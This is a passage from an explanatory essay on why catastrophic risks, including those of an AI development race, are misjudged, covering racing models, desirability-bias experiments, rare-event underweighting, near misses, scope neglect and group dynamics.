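The 15% figure is weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The model requires an estimate of how much a pause would lower the risk, which such answers do not provide. If the risk from racing is 5% instead, equal states honour a joint pause only when *C* exceeds 2.9. The threshold for pausing alone falls to 5.2, because the model ties the speed that a state gains by racing to the risk it takes. The model's assumptions also favour pausing, since a pause removes all of the risk, one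 of the states still wins the full prize, and neither loses anything from the delay.

### Why the models disagree

Roussel and colleagues say their model departs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's by letting the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning, but the older model can represent the same preferences by setting enmity, *e*, to *W*/(1 + *C*). With *W* = 1, the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 for *C* correspond to an enmity of about 0.39 and 0.10. In both models, parties take more care as catastrophe becomes worse relative to losing. The main difference is that teams can adjust safety by small amounts in the older model but can only race or pause in the newer one.

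Tan's model also differs in that its formulas do not equate losing with catastrophe, even though the paper describes the follower's position as certain doom. In the winner-takes-all case, a state that loses the race without a catastrophe gets zero, while the harm from a catastrophe can be any size. The size of that harm does not affect the state's choice because restraint does not change the risk. To answer Tan, a critic has to show that restraint would make catastrophe less likely, not only that extinction is worse than losing to a rival.

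The size of a shared danger could affect a race by changing what the rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, with a shared danger that begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm that pauses leaves its rival alone in front, and the rival may then prefer to stop for its own sake. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is racing. At an intermediate level, both racing and a safe joint pace are possible, and at a high level only the safe pace remains. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. They contradict the claim that the size of a shared danger never matters, but they also confirm that well-informed firms will race when they consider the danger small enough to be worth the profit.

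*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that know the risk exactly and, once the risk is high, would each stop if the other did. If each sees at once when the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. But both may continue until disaster is certain if the news arrives too slowly, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster news does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied a different kind of information and found that knowing a rival's capability increases the danger.

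Real parties have to estimate all these quantities, so a race may involve both a strategic problem and a misjudgement. The party with a private gain of 50 and a possible loss of 9,000 would cut the risk by two percentage points if it held back. If it wrongly believes that the cut would be only 0.2 points, it puts the benefit of restraint at 18, less than its private gain, and races. It might still correctly put the total risk at 10%, so an interviewer who asked only how likely the catastrophe was would find no error. Researchers therefore need to ask how likely the catastrophe is if the party races and how likely it is if the party holds back.

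## Does not wanting something make it seem less likely?

The parties in these models race even though they know the risk. Real people may also underestimate the risk, and one possible reason is that they do not want the disaster. Desirability bias, also called wishful thinking, occurs when what people want changes what they expect. For example, a farmer with hay drying in her field shows this bias if she gives rain a 40% chance but would have said 60% under the same sky if she had no hay to lose.

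*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) points out that people can be too optimistic for reasons unrelated to their wishes. For example, someone may underestimate the risk of a disease because nobody has explained what makes a person vulnerable to it. Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants, and people can be overconfident that something bad will happen. An investor who is certain the market will crash when the chance is only 50% is overconfident, but he is not thinking wishfully unless he has bet on the crash.

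People can also have higher expectations of an outcome when they believe they control it, sometimes with good reason. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, which makes her more likely to win. Researchers therefore usually test for desirability bias with outcomes that participants cannot influence. But the parties to an unwanted catastrophe can influence whether it happens. A government that dreads a war may reasonably consider it less likely because it plans to work hard for peace.

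Surveys cannot easily show whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but what voters knew about a candidate may also have shaped both their preference and their forecast, or some voters may have backed the man they expected to win. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

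### Predictions move more than probabilities

Marks ran an early experiment of this kind in 1951. She gave children packs of cards, told them what share of each pack had pictures, and asked whether they expected to draw a picture. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Irwin found a much smaller effect when he tested undergraduates in 1953. They expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% of the time when it would lose them.

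The psychologist Julian Rotter objected that people in such experiments may say what they hope for, since they have no reason to separate their hopes from their expectations. Later experimenters paid participants for accurate predictions or told them to be accurate. Krizan and Windschitl found that these measures made little difference, although they had too few studies to rule out an effect.

Their meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier experiments, included only studies that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no real control over it. They left Marks's result out of the averages because it was far larger than the others and came from the only study of children.

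| Setting | What participants gave | Samples | Average effect of desire | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 12 | odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | *g* = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| More natural events | Probability | 5 | *g* = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that desire made no difference. A ratio of 2.26 means that if half of the participants predict an outcome when they do not want it, about 69% predict it when they do. *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In games of chance, desire therefore had a moderate effect on what people predicted but no detectable effect on the probabilities they stated. For more natural events, it had a small effect on stated probabilities.

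The 0.20 is an average of very uneven results. In two experiments on dart throwing, people gave members of their own team a better chance than the opposing team did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, so wanting the teammate to win had no overall effect. Krizan and Windschitl also describe an experiment in which participants would get a lottery ticket either if the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points or more in a week or if it didn't. Their estimates of the chance of such a move did not depend on which result would earn them the ticket, possibly because the most accurate participant would receive a cash prize.

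The difference between predictions and probabilities matters because only a wrong probability counts as misjudgement. A minister who has to say yes or no may predict that there will be no war while believing that the risk is 30%. If the evidence supports 30%, the minister has not misjudged the risk.

But the null result for probabilities in games of chance is weaker than it looks, because participants usually knew how many cards of each kind were in the pack and could calculate the right answer. Nobody has such figures for an unprecedented catastrophe.

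One card experiment did find an effect on confidence. Biner and colleagues (1998) made half of their participants hungry, then offered all of them a hamburger if they drew the winning card out of ten. The hungry participants wanted the hamburger more and were more confident of drawing the card. This fits the idea that need can affect beliefs as well as choices, but a single experiment is weak evidence for it.

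### Guessing in the hopeful direction

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, tried to find out why desire affects predictions about cards so reliably. They first ruled out hints from the experimenters as the cause. Fifteen students saw on a screen which marks on the cards would win or lose them a dollar, but the experimenter drawing the cards could not see this information. Students also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted a mark 50% of the time when it would change nothing, 69% when it would win them a dollar, and 38% when it would lose them one. Not wanting a mark therefore lowered predictions of it by 12 percentage points.

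The next experiment replaced the cards with trivia questions for some participants. A student might win a dollar if blue whales turned out to be louder than lions, whatever the student answered. The effect almost disappeared. Students chose an answer 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar if true and 52% of the time when it would lose them one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, the researchers added questions so obscure that participants could do little more than guess, such as whether Paris established its first police force in 1667 or 1676. On these questions, participants chose the answer that would win them money 48% of the time and the answer that would lose them money 31% of the time.

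Windschitl and colleagues explain this as "biased guessing", in which people assess the evidence fairly realistically but guess the outcome they would like when a prediction feels arbitrary. A student who thinks the lion is probably louder would contradict herself by answering "whale", but one who knows that four cards in ten have a blue mark can guess blue without contradiction, because blue does come up that often. If desire had instead distorted how people weighed evidence, or had led them to demand less evidence for welcome answers, the effect should also have appeared on the ordinary trivia questions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in bias between the obscure and the ordinary questions was not statistically significant.

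Cards involve only chance and trivia questions only a lack of knowledge, but real dangers usually combine the two. A government does not know what its rival is planning, and even if it did, an accident could still start a war. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reproduced this combination with toy cars. Students joined a blue or a yellow team and earned points towards a snack when their team's car won. They could examine but not test each pair of cars before predicting the winner. Some races ran on smooth tracks, and others ran over a board with posts and rough patches that diverted the cars unpredictably.

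In the first study, when the two cars looked equally fast, 75% of predictions by students on the yellow team were for a yellow win, compared with 43% by students on the blue team. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 10% and 2%. When the yellow car looked faster, they were 85% and 83%, too close to count as a difference. Hope therefore had little effect on predictions when the evidence clearly favoured one side. Across all the studies, which included a computer game with robots, the average effect was large, at 1.11 standard deviations.

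The researchers had also expected people to guess more hopefully when chance played a bigger part. This did not happen with the cars, even when there were so many obstacles that the slower car won a third of the races between unequal cars, and it happened only slightly in the robot game. Students also showed the bias on the smooth tracks, where chance played almost no part, so biased guessing about random events cannot be the whole explanation. The main analyses covered only predictions, so they do not show that students on the two teams would have given their cars different probabilities of winning.

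### Threats of electric shocks and lost money

Most of these experiments offered people something to hope for, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had something to fear, in five experiments with a total of 1,714 participants.

In the first experiment, participants saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous, meaning that it brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Each participant's pain ratings had helped set the shock's strength. Participants' answers about the tilt did not affect the shock, and accurate answers earned money, so they did best by reporting what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous.

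The other experiments used money instead of shocks. In most of them, participants started with a sum and could lose part of it whenever the dangerous pattern appeared. The table's last column gives the bias, which is accuracy on the harmless patterns minus accuracy on the dangerous ones. For the group that could only gain money, the bias is accuracy on the patterns that brought a gain minus accuracy on those that did not.

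| Experiment | Participants | Task | Money or shock at stake | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 |
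| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified an average of 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. If half of the patterns were dangerous, participants reported a harmless one about 54% of the time.

Engelmann and colleagues used trials in which no loss was possible to check whether anxiety had just made people worse at the task. Accuracy on those trials fell between the other two figures, as one would expect if the threat pushed answers towards the harmless pattern. They also asked participants in three of the experiments what had determined the losses. The 81% who understood that their own answers had no effect showed about as much bias as the rest.

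In all of the first four experiments, the bias was larger when the evidence was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the most difficult patterns and about 2.5 points for the others.

### What did not change the bias

Before looking at payments and stakes, Engelmann and colleagues set out a model in which people weigh the comfort of a hopeful belief against its costs. In the model, the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, is

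*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*).

Here *σ* is how much a person suffers from anxiety about the future, *q* is the chance of harm after a dangerous pattern, and *Z* is how bad the harm is. *M* is the payment for accuracy, and *λ* is the mental effort of deceiving oneself, which increases as the evidence becomes clearer. In the formula, doubling the harm doubles the bias, and a higher payment for accuracy reduces the bias.

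The experiments gave little support to either prediction. The experimenters raised the payment for a correct answer as much as 200-fold, from £0.05 to £10. Participants took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments they were no more accurate and no less biased. In the second experiment, increasing the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 raised average reported anxiety from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only about 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 6 points, so larger losses may still have a moderate effect.

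Higher payment reduced bias only when effort could make the evidence clearer. In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots and could count them. Those who said they sometimes counted showed less bias when the payment was high. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias at either payment. More than half of the participants never counted, and a higher payment did not reduce their bias.

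Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, but no further. This would explain why a person might be just as biased about a loss of £0.10 as about a loss of £5, and why investigating a danger reduces the bias more than being offered money to judge it correctly.

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time a certain pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time. Both groups could expect to end up with about £8, but only the first showed wishful thinking. The second was slightly pessimistic. Some of its members may have hedged by reporting "no gain", since they could win the accuracy bonus as consolation if they were right. Engelmann and colleagues think the difference helps explain why earlier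 laboratory studies, which mostly offered gains, found so little wishful thinking.

### Reasons a feared outcome can seem more likely

Not wanting an outcome could also make people expect it more. Krizan and Windschitl describe several ways this might happen. Bad news tends to attract more attention than good news, so someone with a lot to lose may notice every unfavourable sign. Anxious people may picture a disaster repeatedly, and outcomes that are easy to picture tend to seem more likely. Some people expect the worst on purpose to protect themselves from disappointment. In the pattern experiments, some participants leaned towards the dangerous answer, although most leaned the other way.

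The severity effect is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because it is worse. Windschitl and colleagues describe the evidence on whether preferences affect likelihood judgements as mixed, citing Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) among others. They also cite Bilgin (2012), whose title, *Losses loom more likely than gains*, describes the opposite of wishful thinking. A nuclear war is deeply unwanted and easy to picture, so these influences could push a person's estimate in opposite directions, and laboratory results do not establish which would be stronger.

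Separate research on "unrealistic optimism" finds that most people consider themselves less at risk than others. Most people can be right about this. In a town of 100 households, 10 might live beside the river with a 50% risk of flooding, while the other 90 live on a hill with a 1% risk. If everyone knew these figures, the 90 households on the hill would correctly say that their own risk was below the average of 5.9%. Krizan and Windschitl left such comparisons out of their review because people can also rate their own risk too low simply by thinking about themselves and not about others.

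Other researchers have reported that people change their estimates more after good news about their future than after bad news. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022) argue that this pattern could arise even if people were revising their beliefs correctly. For example, Anna believes that the average risk of a disease is 30% and, because she is healthy, puts her own risk at 20%. A researcher tells her that the average is 30%. She seems to ignore bad news when she keeps her estimate at 20%, because the figure is higher than her own, but she has learned nothing new. Paul puts both the average risk and his own at 40%. When he hears the same figure, he lowers his estimate to 30%. Together, Anna and Paul seem to accept good news and reject bad news, although neither has let a wish affect their estimate.

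The pattern experiments avoid this problem because the same tilt was dangerous in some trials and harmless in others. But the criticism does apply to a common inference about catastrophes. When many people expect to escape a disaster, that is evidence of wishful thinking only if they would have judged the disaster more likely had they minded it less.

### From small losses to catastrophes

The most useful result for understanding catastrophes is that people who receive an unclear sign of danger may lean towards the harmless interpretation, even when they would earn more by being accurate. An operator at a chemical plant who sees an odd gauge reading is in a fairly similar position. If the experiments are a guide, threatening to punish the operator for missing a fault may do little on its own, while a second gauge or time to investigate may help.

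Biased guessing could matter even if nobody's probabilities are wrong. Officials who see the evidence for and against an attack as evenly balanced may still have to choose one plan, and they may plan for the outcome they prefer. Clear evidence should leave less room for this, so biased guessing more plausibly explains errors about ambiguous threats than errors about well-documented ones.

The bias measured in the laboratory was much smaller than the error made by Martin, who mistook a 10% risk for a 1% risk. In the shock experiment, participants' average stated confidence that they had seen the dangerous pattern was 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. If the same change in odds applied to a disaster with a 10% risk, which nobody has tested, people would put the risk at about 9.5%. The same calculation for the second experiment, which had the largest bias, would give about 7%. Even an estimate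 of 7% would have led Martin to refuse his project.

However, some people seem more prone to the bias than others, which an average can hide. Participants who showed a strong bias in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half too. If one such person ran a leading project in a race, their bias could matter more than the average bias.

The experiments also don't show how the bias changes when the loss is enormous. The largest loss in any single trial was £5, and the wait for it lasted seconds. The closest evidence on a devastating personal loss concerns Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. Engelmann and colleagues cite research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), who found that people at risk of the disease were optimistic about their chances and reluctant to take the test. This looks like wishful thinking, but without an experiment it is hard to rule out other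 causes of their optimism.

Participants also had no way to prevent the shock or the loss, whereas the parties to an unwanted catastrophe can act to prevent it. Being able to act might reduce the bias, because an alarming belief, though unpleasant, is then useful. But it might also give people a new reason to stay calm, if they overestimate what they could do at the last minute. Engelmann and colleagues propose testing whether the chance to take a costly preventive action reduces wishful thinking.

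Desirability bias therefore plausibly contributes to misjudgement when the signs of danger are unclear, but its measured effects are too small to be the only reason someone would treat a substantial risk as negligible. A lack of precedent, or an organisation's reasons for ignoring bad news, could produce much larger errors.

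## Why a disaster that has never happened is hard to expect

Suppose a house beside a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year. The chance that its owner sees no flood in 20 years is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. If 1,000 such owners each judged the risk from their own 20 years, about 818 would conclude that it was zero. The other 182 would have seen at least one flood, so they would put the risk at 5% a year or more. The average estimate would be about right, but most owners would be too optimistic and the rest far too pessimistic. Desirability bias doesn't cause these errors, because an owner who hoped for a flood would have seen the same dry years.

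Twenty years without a flood are weak evidence that a property is safe. A property with no flood risk is certain to stay dry that long, but one with a 1% risk each year still has an 82% chance of doing so. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give "no risk" only a 55% chance. Even with a risk of 14% a year, about one owner in twenty would see no flood in that time.

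Human extinction is the extreme case, and Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate it because it has never happened. No one can find an earlier human extinction in history, however high the risk has been.

### Sampling a danger and reading about it

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about rare events. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money.

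In one choice, which resembled a decision about insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, a slightly larger loss on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons, so 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected chose the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent results also counted for more, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

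People who read about a rare event often make the opposite error and choose as if it were more likely than it is. Offered 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, although it pays more on average. Of those who pressed the buttons, 88% took it. Yudkowsky reports that people also greatly overestimate the number of deaths from rare causes, and that a follow-up study found their errors closely tracked how often two newspapers reported each cause. So people are more likely to underestimate a danger if they have neither experienced it nor heard much about it, but rarity alone does not make them do so.

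Later research also found a gap between experience and description, but usually a smaller one. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, it averages 13.3 percentage points for probabilities of 5% or less. Researchers disagree about the cause. Fox and Hadar (2006) attribute the gap to unlucky samples, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for such samples. A town could correct a sampling error by pooling its flood records with those of a hundred other towns, but if Barron and Ursino are right, its residents might still neglect the risk after seeing the pooled figures.

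Regular reports could make people underestimate rare disasters even more. In the three experiments in *Super-underweighting of rare events* (2016), participants who repeatedly saw summaries of past outcomes gave rare events less weight than before. A factory that truthfully posts "no accidents" every week may have this effect on its staff.

These experiments measured choices rather than stated beliefs. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment* cites several studies in which people overestimated how often a rare event had occurred but gave it too little weight when making decisions. Someone may therefore state a reasonable probability and act as if it were much lower.

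### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that a near miss often increases people's optimism, even though it gives them some experience of the danger. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. People tend to judge such an event as a success, they argue, and so feel safer afterwards. In their first experiment, participants rated a project manager whose project had ended in success, a near miss or failure. In another, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read about near misses, which separated the effect of the near misses from that of the failure data.

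Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the work to natural disasters in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. People who had been through a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane took fewer precautions than others. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the studies included professional risk experts as well as members of the public. In much of this research, people say what they would do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they do as a real storm approaches.

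Some reassurance after an escape is reasonable. Suppose a town does not know whether hurricanes that come near it strike 10% or 40% of the time. It considers the two figures equally likely, so it estimates a 25% chance that the next hurricane to come near will strike. If that hurricane misses, the town should give the lower figure a 60% chance, and its estimate for the following one falls to 22%. It would be a mistake to treat this small drop as proof of safety. If the town already knew the figure was 40%, the escape would give it no reason to lower its estimate.

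A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when each happens, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. An article on PreventionWeb attributes the difference to how people interpret what happened. If trees happen to shield a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that the mudslide almost destroyed it. Similarly, one person may conclude from the false alarm of 1983 that the safeguards against accidental nuclear war work, and another that they depended on one officer's judgement.

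### A 1% risk each year or a 26% risk over thirty years

Few Americans insure against floods. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) reports that only 17% of homeowners in the area devastated by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. Of those who suffered damage from Hurricane Florence the following year, an estimated 15% were insured against floods.

People may have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they ignore a danger altogether. Experience may also limit the size of the disaster they consider. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who called people on flood plains "prisoners of their experience" because they seemed to treat recent floods as the largest worth worrying about. Dams and levees make small floods rarer, and people take fewer precautions. Each remaining flood can then do so much more damage that the average yearly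 damage increases.

Low demand for insurance does not by itself show that people misjudge the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes "charity hazard", in which people or firms take less care because they expect the government to pay part of their losses. A homeowner who expects such help could know the probability of a flood and still decline insurance.

In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested whether the wording of a risk affects people's decisions about it. In each round, participants started with $95 and could either pay $0.45 or take a 1% chance of losing $45. One group read that the chance of a loss was 1% in one round, while the other read the same risk described as a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. Participants made 15 decisions and learned after each one whether the loss had occurred.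 One in every 100 participants played for real money. Later studies described the same choice as flood insurance and used an invented currency.

| Study | Participants | Chose protection in round 1 after reading "1%" | Increase after reading "26% over 30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
| 2: flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| 3: flood insurance, with gains and losses carried forward | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
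| 4: flood insurance, residents of flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |

The effect did not fade over the 15 rounds, even though participants usually saw no loss. It may have been smaller in the fourth study because more of those residents chose insurance anyway, or because the study also tested showing both figures together. People responded strongly to a larger probability, but less strongly when it covered a very long time.

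In the first two studies, participants who saw a loss in the fourth round were about 7 percentage points less likely to choose protection in the fifth. This fits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event that has just happened is less likely to happen again soon.

The price of protection equalled the average loss, so neither buying it nor declining it was a mistake. The experiments show that concern depends on how a risk is stated, but not which statement leads to better decisions. Most participants chose protection when they read the 1% figure, so a fixed threshold just above 1% is unlikely for most people. But they had to choose with the probability in front of them, whereas a homeowner may never consider whether to buy protection.

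### The chain reaction that would not spread

A safety record is also a poor guide if someone changes the conditions that produced it. In 1940 *Scientific American* published J. Harrington's article *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, which responded to fears that uranium experiments might blow up New York. Anders Sandberg's blog post of the same name uses the article to show how a sound experiment can be used to support an unjustified assurance.

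When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes at least one more on average, the reaction sustains itself. A French team had tested this with a large mass of uranium under water. According to the article, the neutrons moved too fast to react with many other atoms, so the reaction died out after a few further splits. The team warned that this result might hold only under the conditions of its experiment, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

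But engineers could change the conditions by slowing the neutrons with a material called a moderator, which makes a reactor possible, or by using an isotope that fast neutrons split, which makes a bomb possible. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began two years after the article. Even Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the first reactor, at first dismissed the idea of a chain-reaction weapon. Yudkowsky reports that Fermi replied "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard, the physicist who proposed it.

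Sandberg argues that this kind of reassurance is reliable only if two things are true. First, either nobody can change the conditions, or the result extends smoothly to new ones. Second, the thing shown to be impossible must matter to the danger. As an example of the second point, he says that AI systems may always make things up, but people make things up too, and people can still be dangerous.

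The Castle Bravo nuclear test came closer to being an unwanted catastrophe than the atomic bomb did, because the bomb's builders wanted it to explode. Yudkowsky reports that the test's designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. Fallout killed at least one person.

Such cases show why a very low calculated risk may be too low, though not how often scientific assurances fail, because people remember the failures. Sandberg encountered this problem when studying fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. The chance that a safety analysis contains an error can be much larger than the risk it calculates. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases is 1%. The overall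 risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Several independent arguments for safety would reduce this problem.

Taking every imagined disaster seriously also creates problems. Sandberg gives the example of summoning a demon army. A sceptic who moves even 1% of the way towards the believers' view ends up with a probability too high to ignore, and the same reasoning applies to countless other strange ideas. Sandberg suggests starting with the dangers that seem most likely and working down the list. A lack of precedent is therefore no evidence that a disaster is likely, so someone has to study how it could happen.

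### Losses too large to feel

People can also state the right probability but give too little weight to the size of the loss. This is scope neglect, in which concern barely grows as the harm increases. Yudkowsky describes a study in which three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The averages were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, people would pay only about four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when the number of deaths was 600 times as high.

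The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture one typical victim, such as a bird soaked in oil, and respond to that picture, so the number of victims has little effect on how they feel. Other researchers think that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, or that they have a fixed amount in mind for environmental causes and give that figure whatever they are asked.

Scope neglect can have the same effect on a decision as underestimating a probability, even when the person judges the probability correctly. Ruth refused a project with a 10% risk of catastrophe because she valued the catastrophe at −900 and had an alternative worth 50. If she felt the loss as only −300, the project would seem to be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, and she would go ahead even if someone reminded her that the risk was 10%.

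Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that extinction triggers a separate mode of thought. People who would be horrified by a child's cancer or a plan to destroy Paris may discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to myths and novels. He presents this as his own observation and notes that nobody had run experiments on the psychology of extinction risk when he wrote in 2008. Another explanation is that people stay calm about anything that seems remote.

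The evidence for the more general biases Yudkowsky cites is stronger. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, only 21% of participants discovered the rule behind a sequence of numbers, because participants looked mainly for examples that fitted their guesses. Yudkowsky reports that repeats of the experiment usually find a rate of about 20%. He also cites a review of 34 experiments by 23 researchers that found consistent overconfidence. Scope neglect has appeared in studies of birds, lakes, wilderness areas and human lives, although these used different questions rather than repeating one experiment exactly. Yudkowsky's assurance that such findings are robust dates from before the 2010s, when many well-known results in psychology failed to replicate, so it isn't enough to show whether each of the other findings would hold up today.

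### Knowing without believing

Some philosophers have argued that a person can know a disaster is coming without really believing it. The French philosopher Henri Bergson recalled in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932) that before 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. He held both views until the war began, and was then struck by how easily something so abstract had become real.

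Jean-Pierre Dupuy uses this memory in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title roughly means "for an enlightened catastrophism". He argues that people fail to act on what they know about a catastrophe because it does not seem possible until it has happened. If he is right, more information will do little. Dupuy proposes that people think of the disaster as a fixed part of the future, so that it seems real enough to make them prevent it. But a disaster they can prevent is not fixed, and people who believed it was would have no reason to try.

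Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, blamed the limits of imagination. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he described a gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill 100,000 people, but nobody can picture or mourn that many deaths. The experiments on scope neglect are consistent with this, but they involved small payments and did not test whether people would build something whose effects they could not imagine.

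Bergson may simply have thought that war was fairly likely and still been shocked when it came, as people often are by events they had given a 30% chance. He also published his recollection 18 years later. A researcher would need to see a difference in behaviour to show that someone knows about a danger without believing in it.

Suppose Clara says her riverside house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, but she stays because she works nearby. If she believes the figure and thinks her job is worth the risk, she should still take precautions that do not affect her job. She might keep important papers upstairs, buy insurance that costs less than her average loss from flooding, or move to a similar house uphill at the same price. If she does none of these, and would not start even if she learned the risk was 5%, she may not really believe the figure she states.

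The same test works with amounts. Ines went ahead with a project that she knew had a 10% risk of catastrophe because her alternative was poor. Success was worth 1,000 more to her than catastrophe, so she should pay up to 10 for a safeguard that lowers the risk to 9%. If she will not pay even 1, her desperate position does not explain her choice. Her tone of voice is much weaker evidence than what she will pay. A surgeon can calmly tell a patient that an operation has a 30% risk of death and mean it, and AI executives who calmly state high risks of disaster may mean it too.

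Clara might also do nothing because she doubts that the precautions work, expects the government to pay for the damage, or is putting the task off. A fair test would therefore offer her a precaution that clearly works, costs almost nothing and protects something the government would not replace.

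## How groups come to ignore a danger

People in a company or a government react to one another, and a group may ignore a danger that most of its members would have noticed alone. Members may take each other's calm as evidence of safety. They may have no reason to get the facts right, because they cannot affect the outcome. Or they may avoid bad news because their colleagues respond to it recklessly, which makes it harder to face.

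### A room filling with smoke

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt something but each takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. Suppose three engineers hear an odd noise from a turbine, and each alone would put the chance of a serious fault at 30%. Each sees the other two carry on working, and thinks a colleague is twice as likely to stay calm if the turbine is sound than if it is faulty. Seeing both stay calm lowers each engineer's estimate to about 10%. But the colleagues are calm only because they are watching each other too. If the three had compared their first impressions, each would have learned that the other two were also worried.

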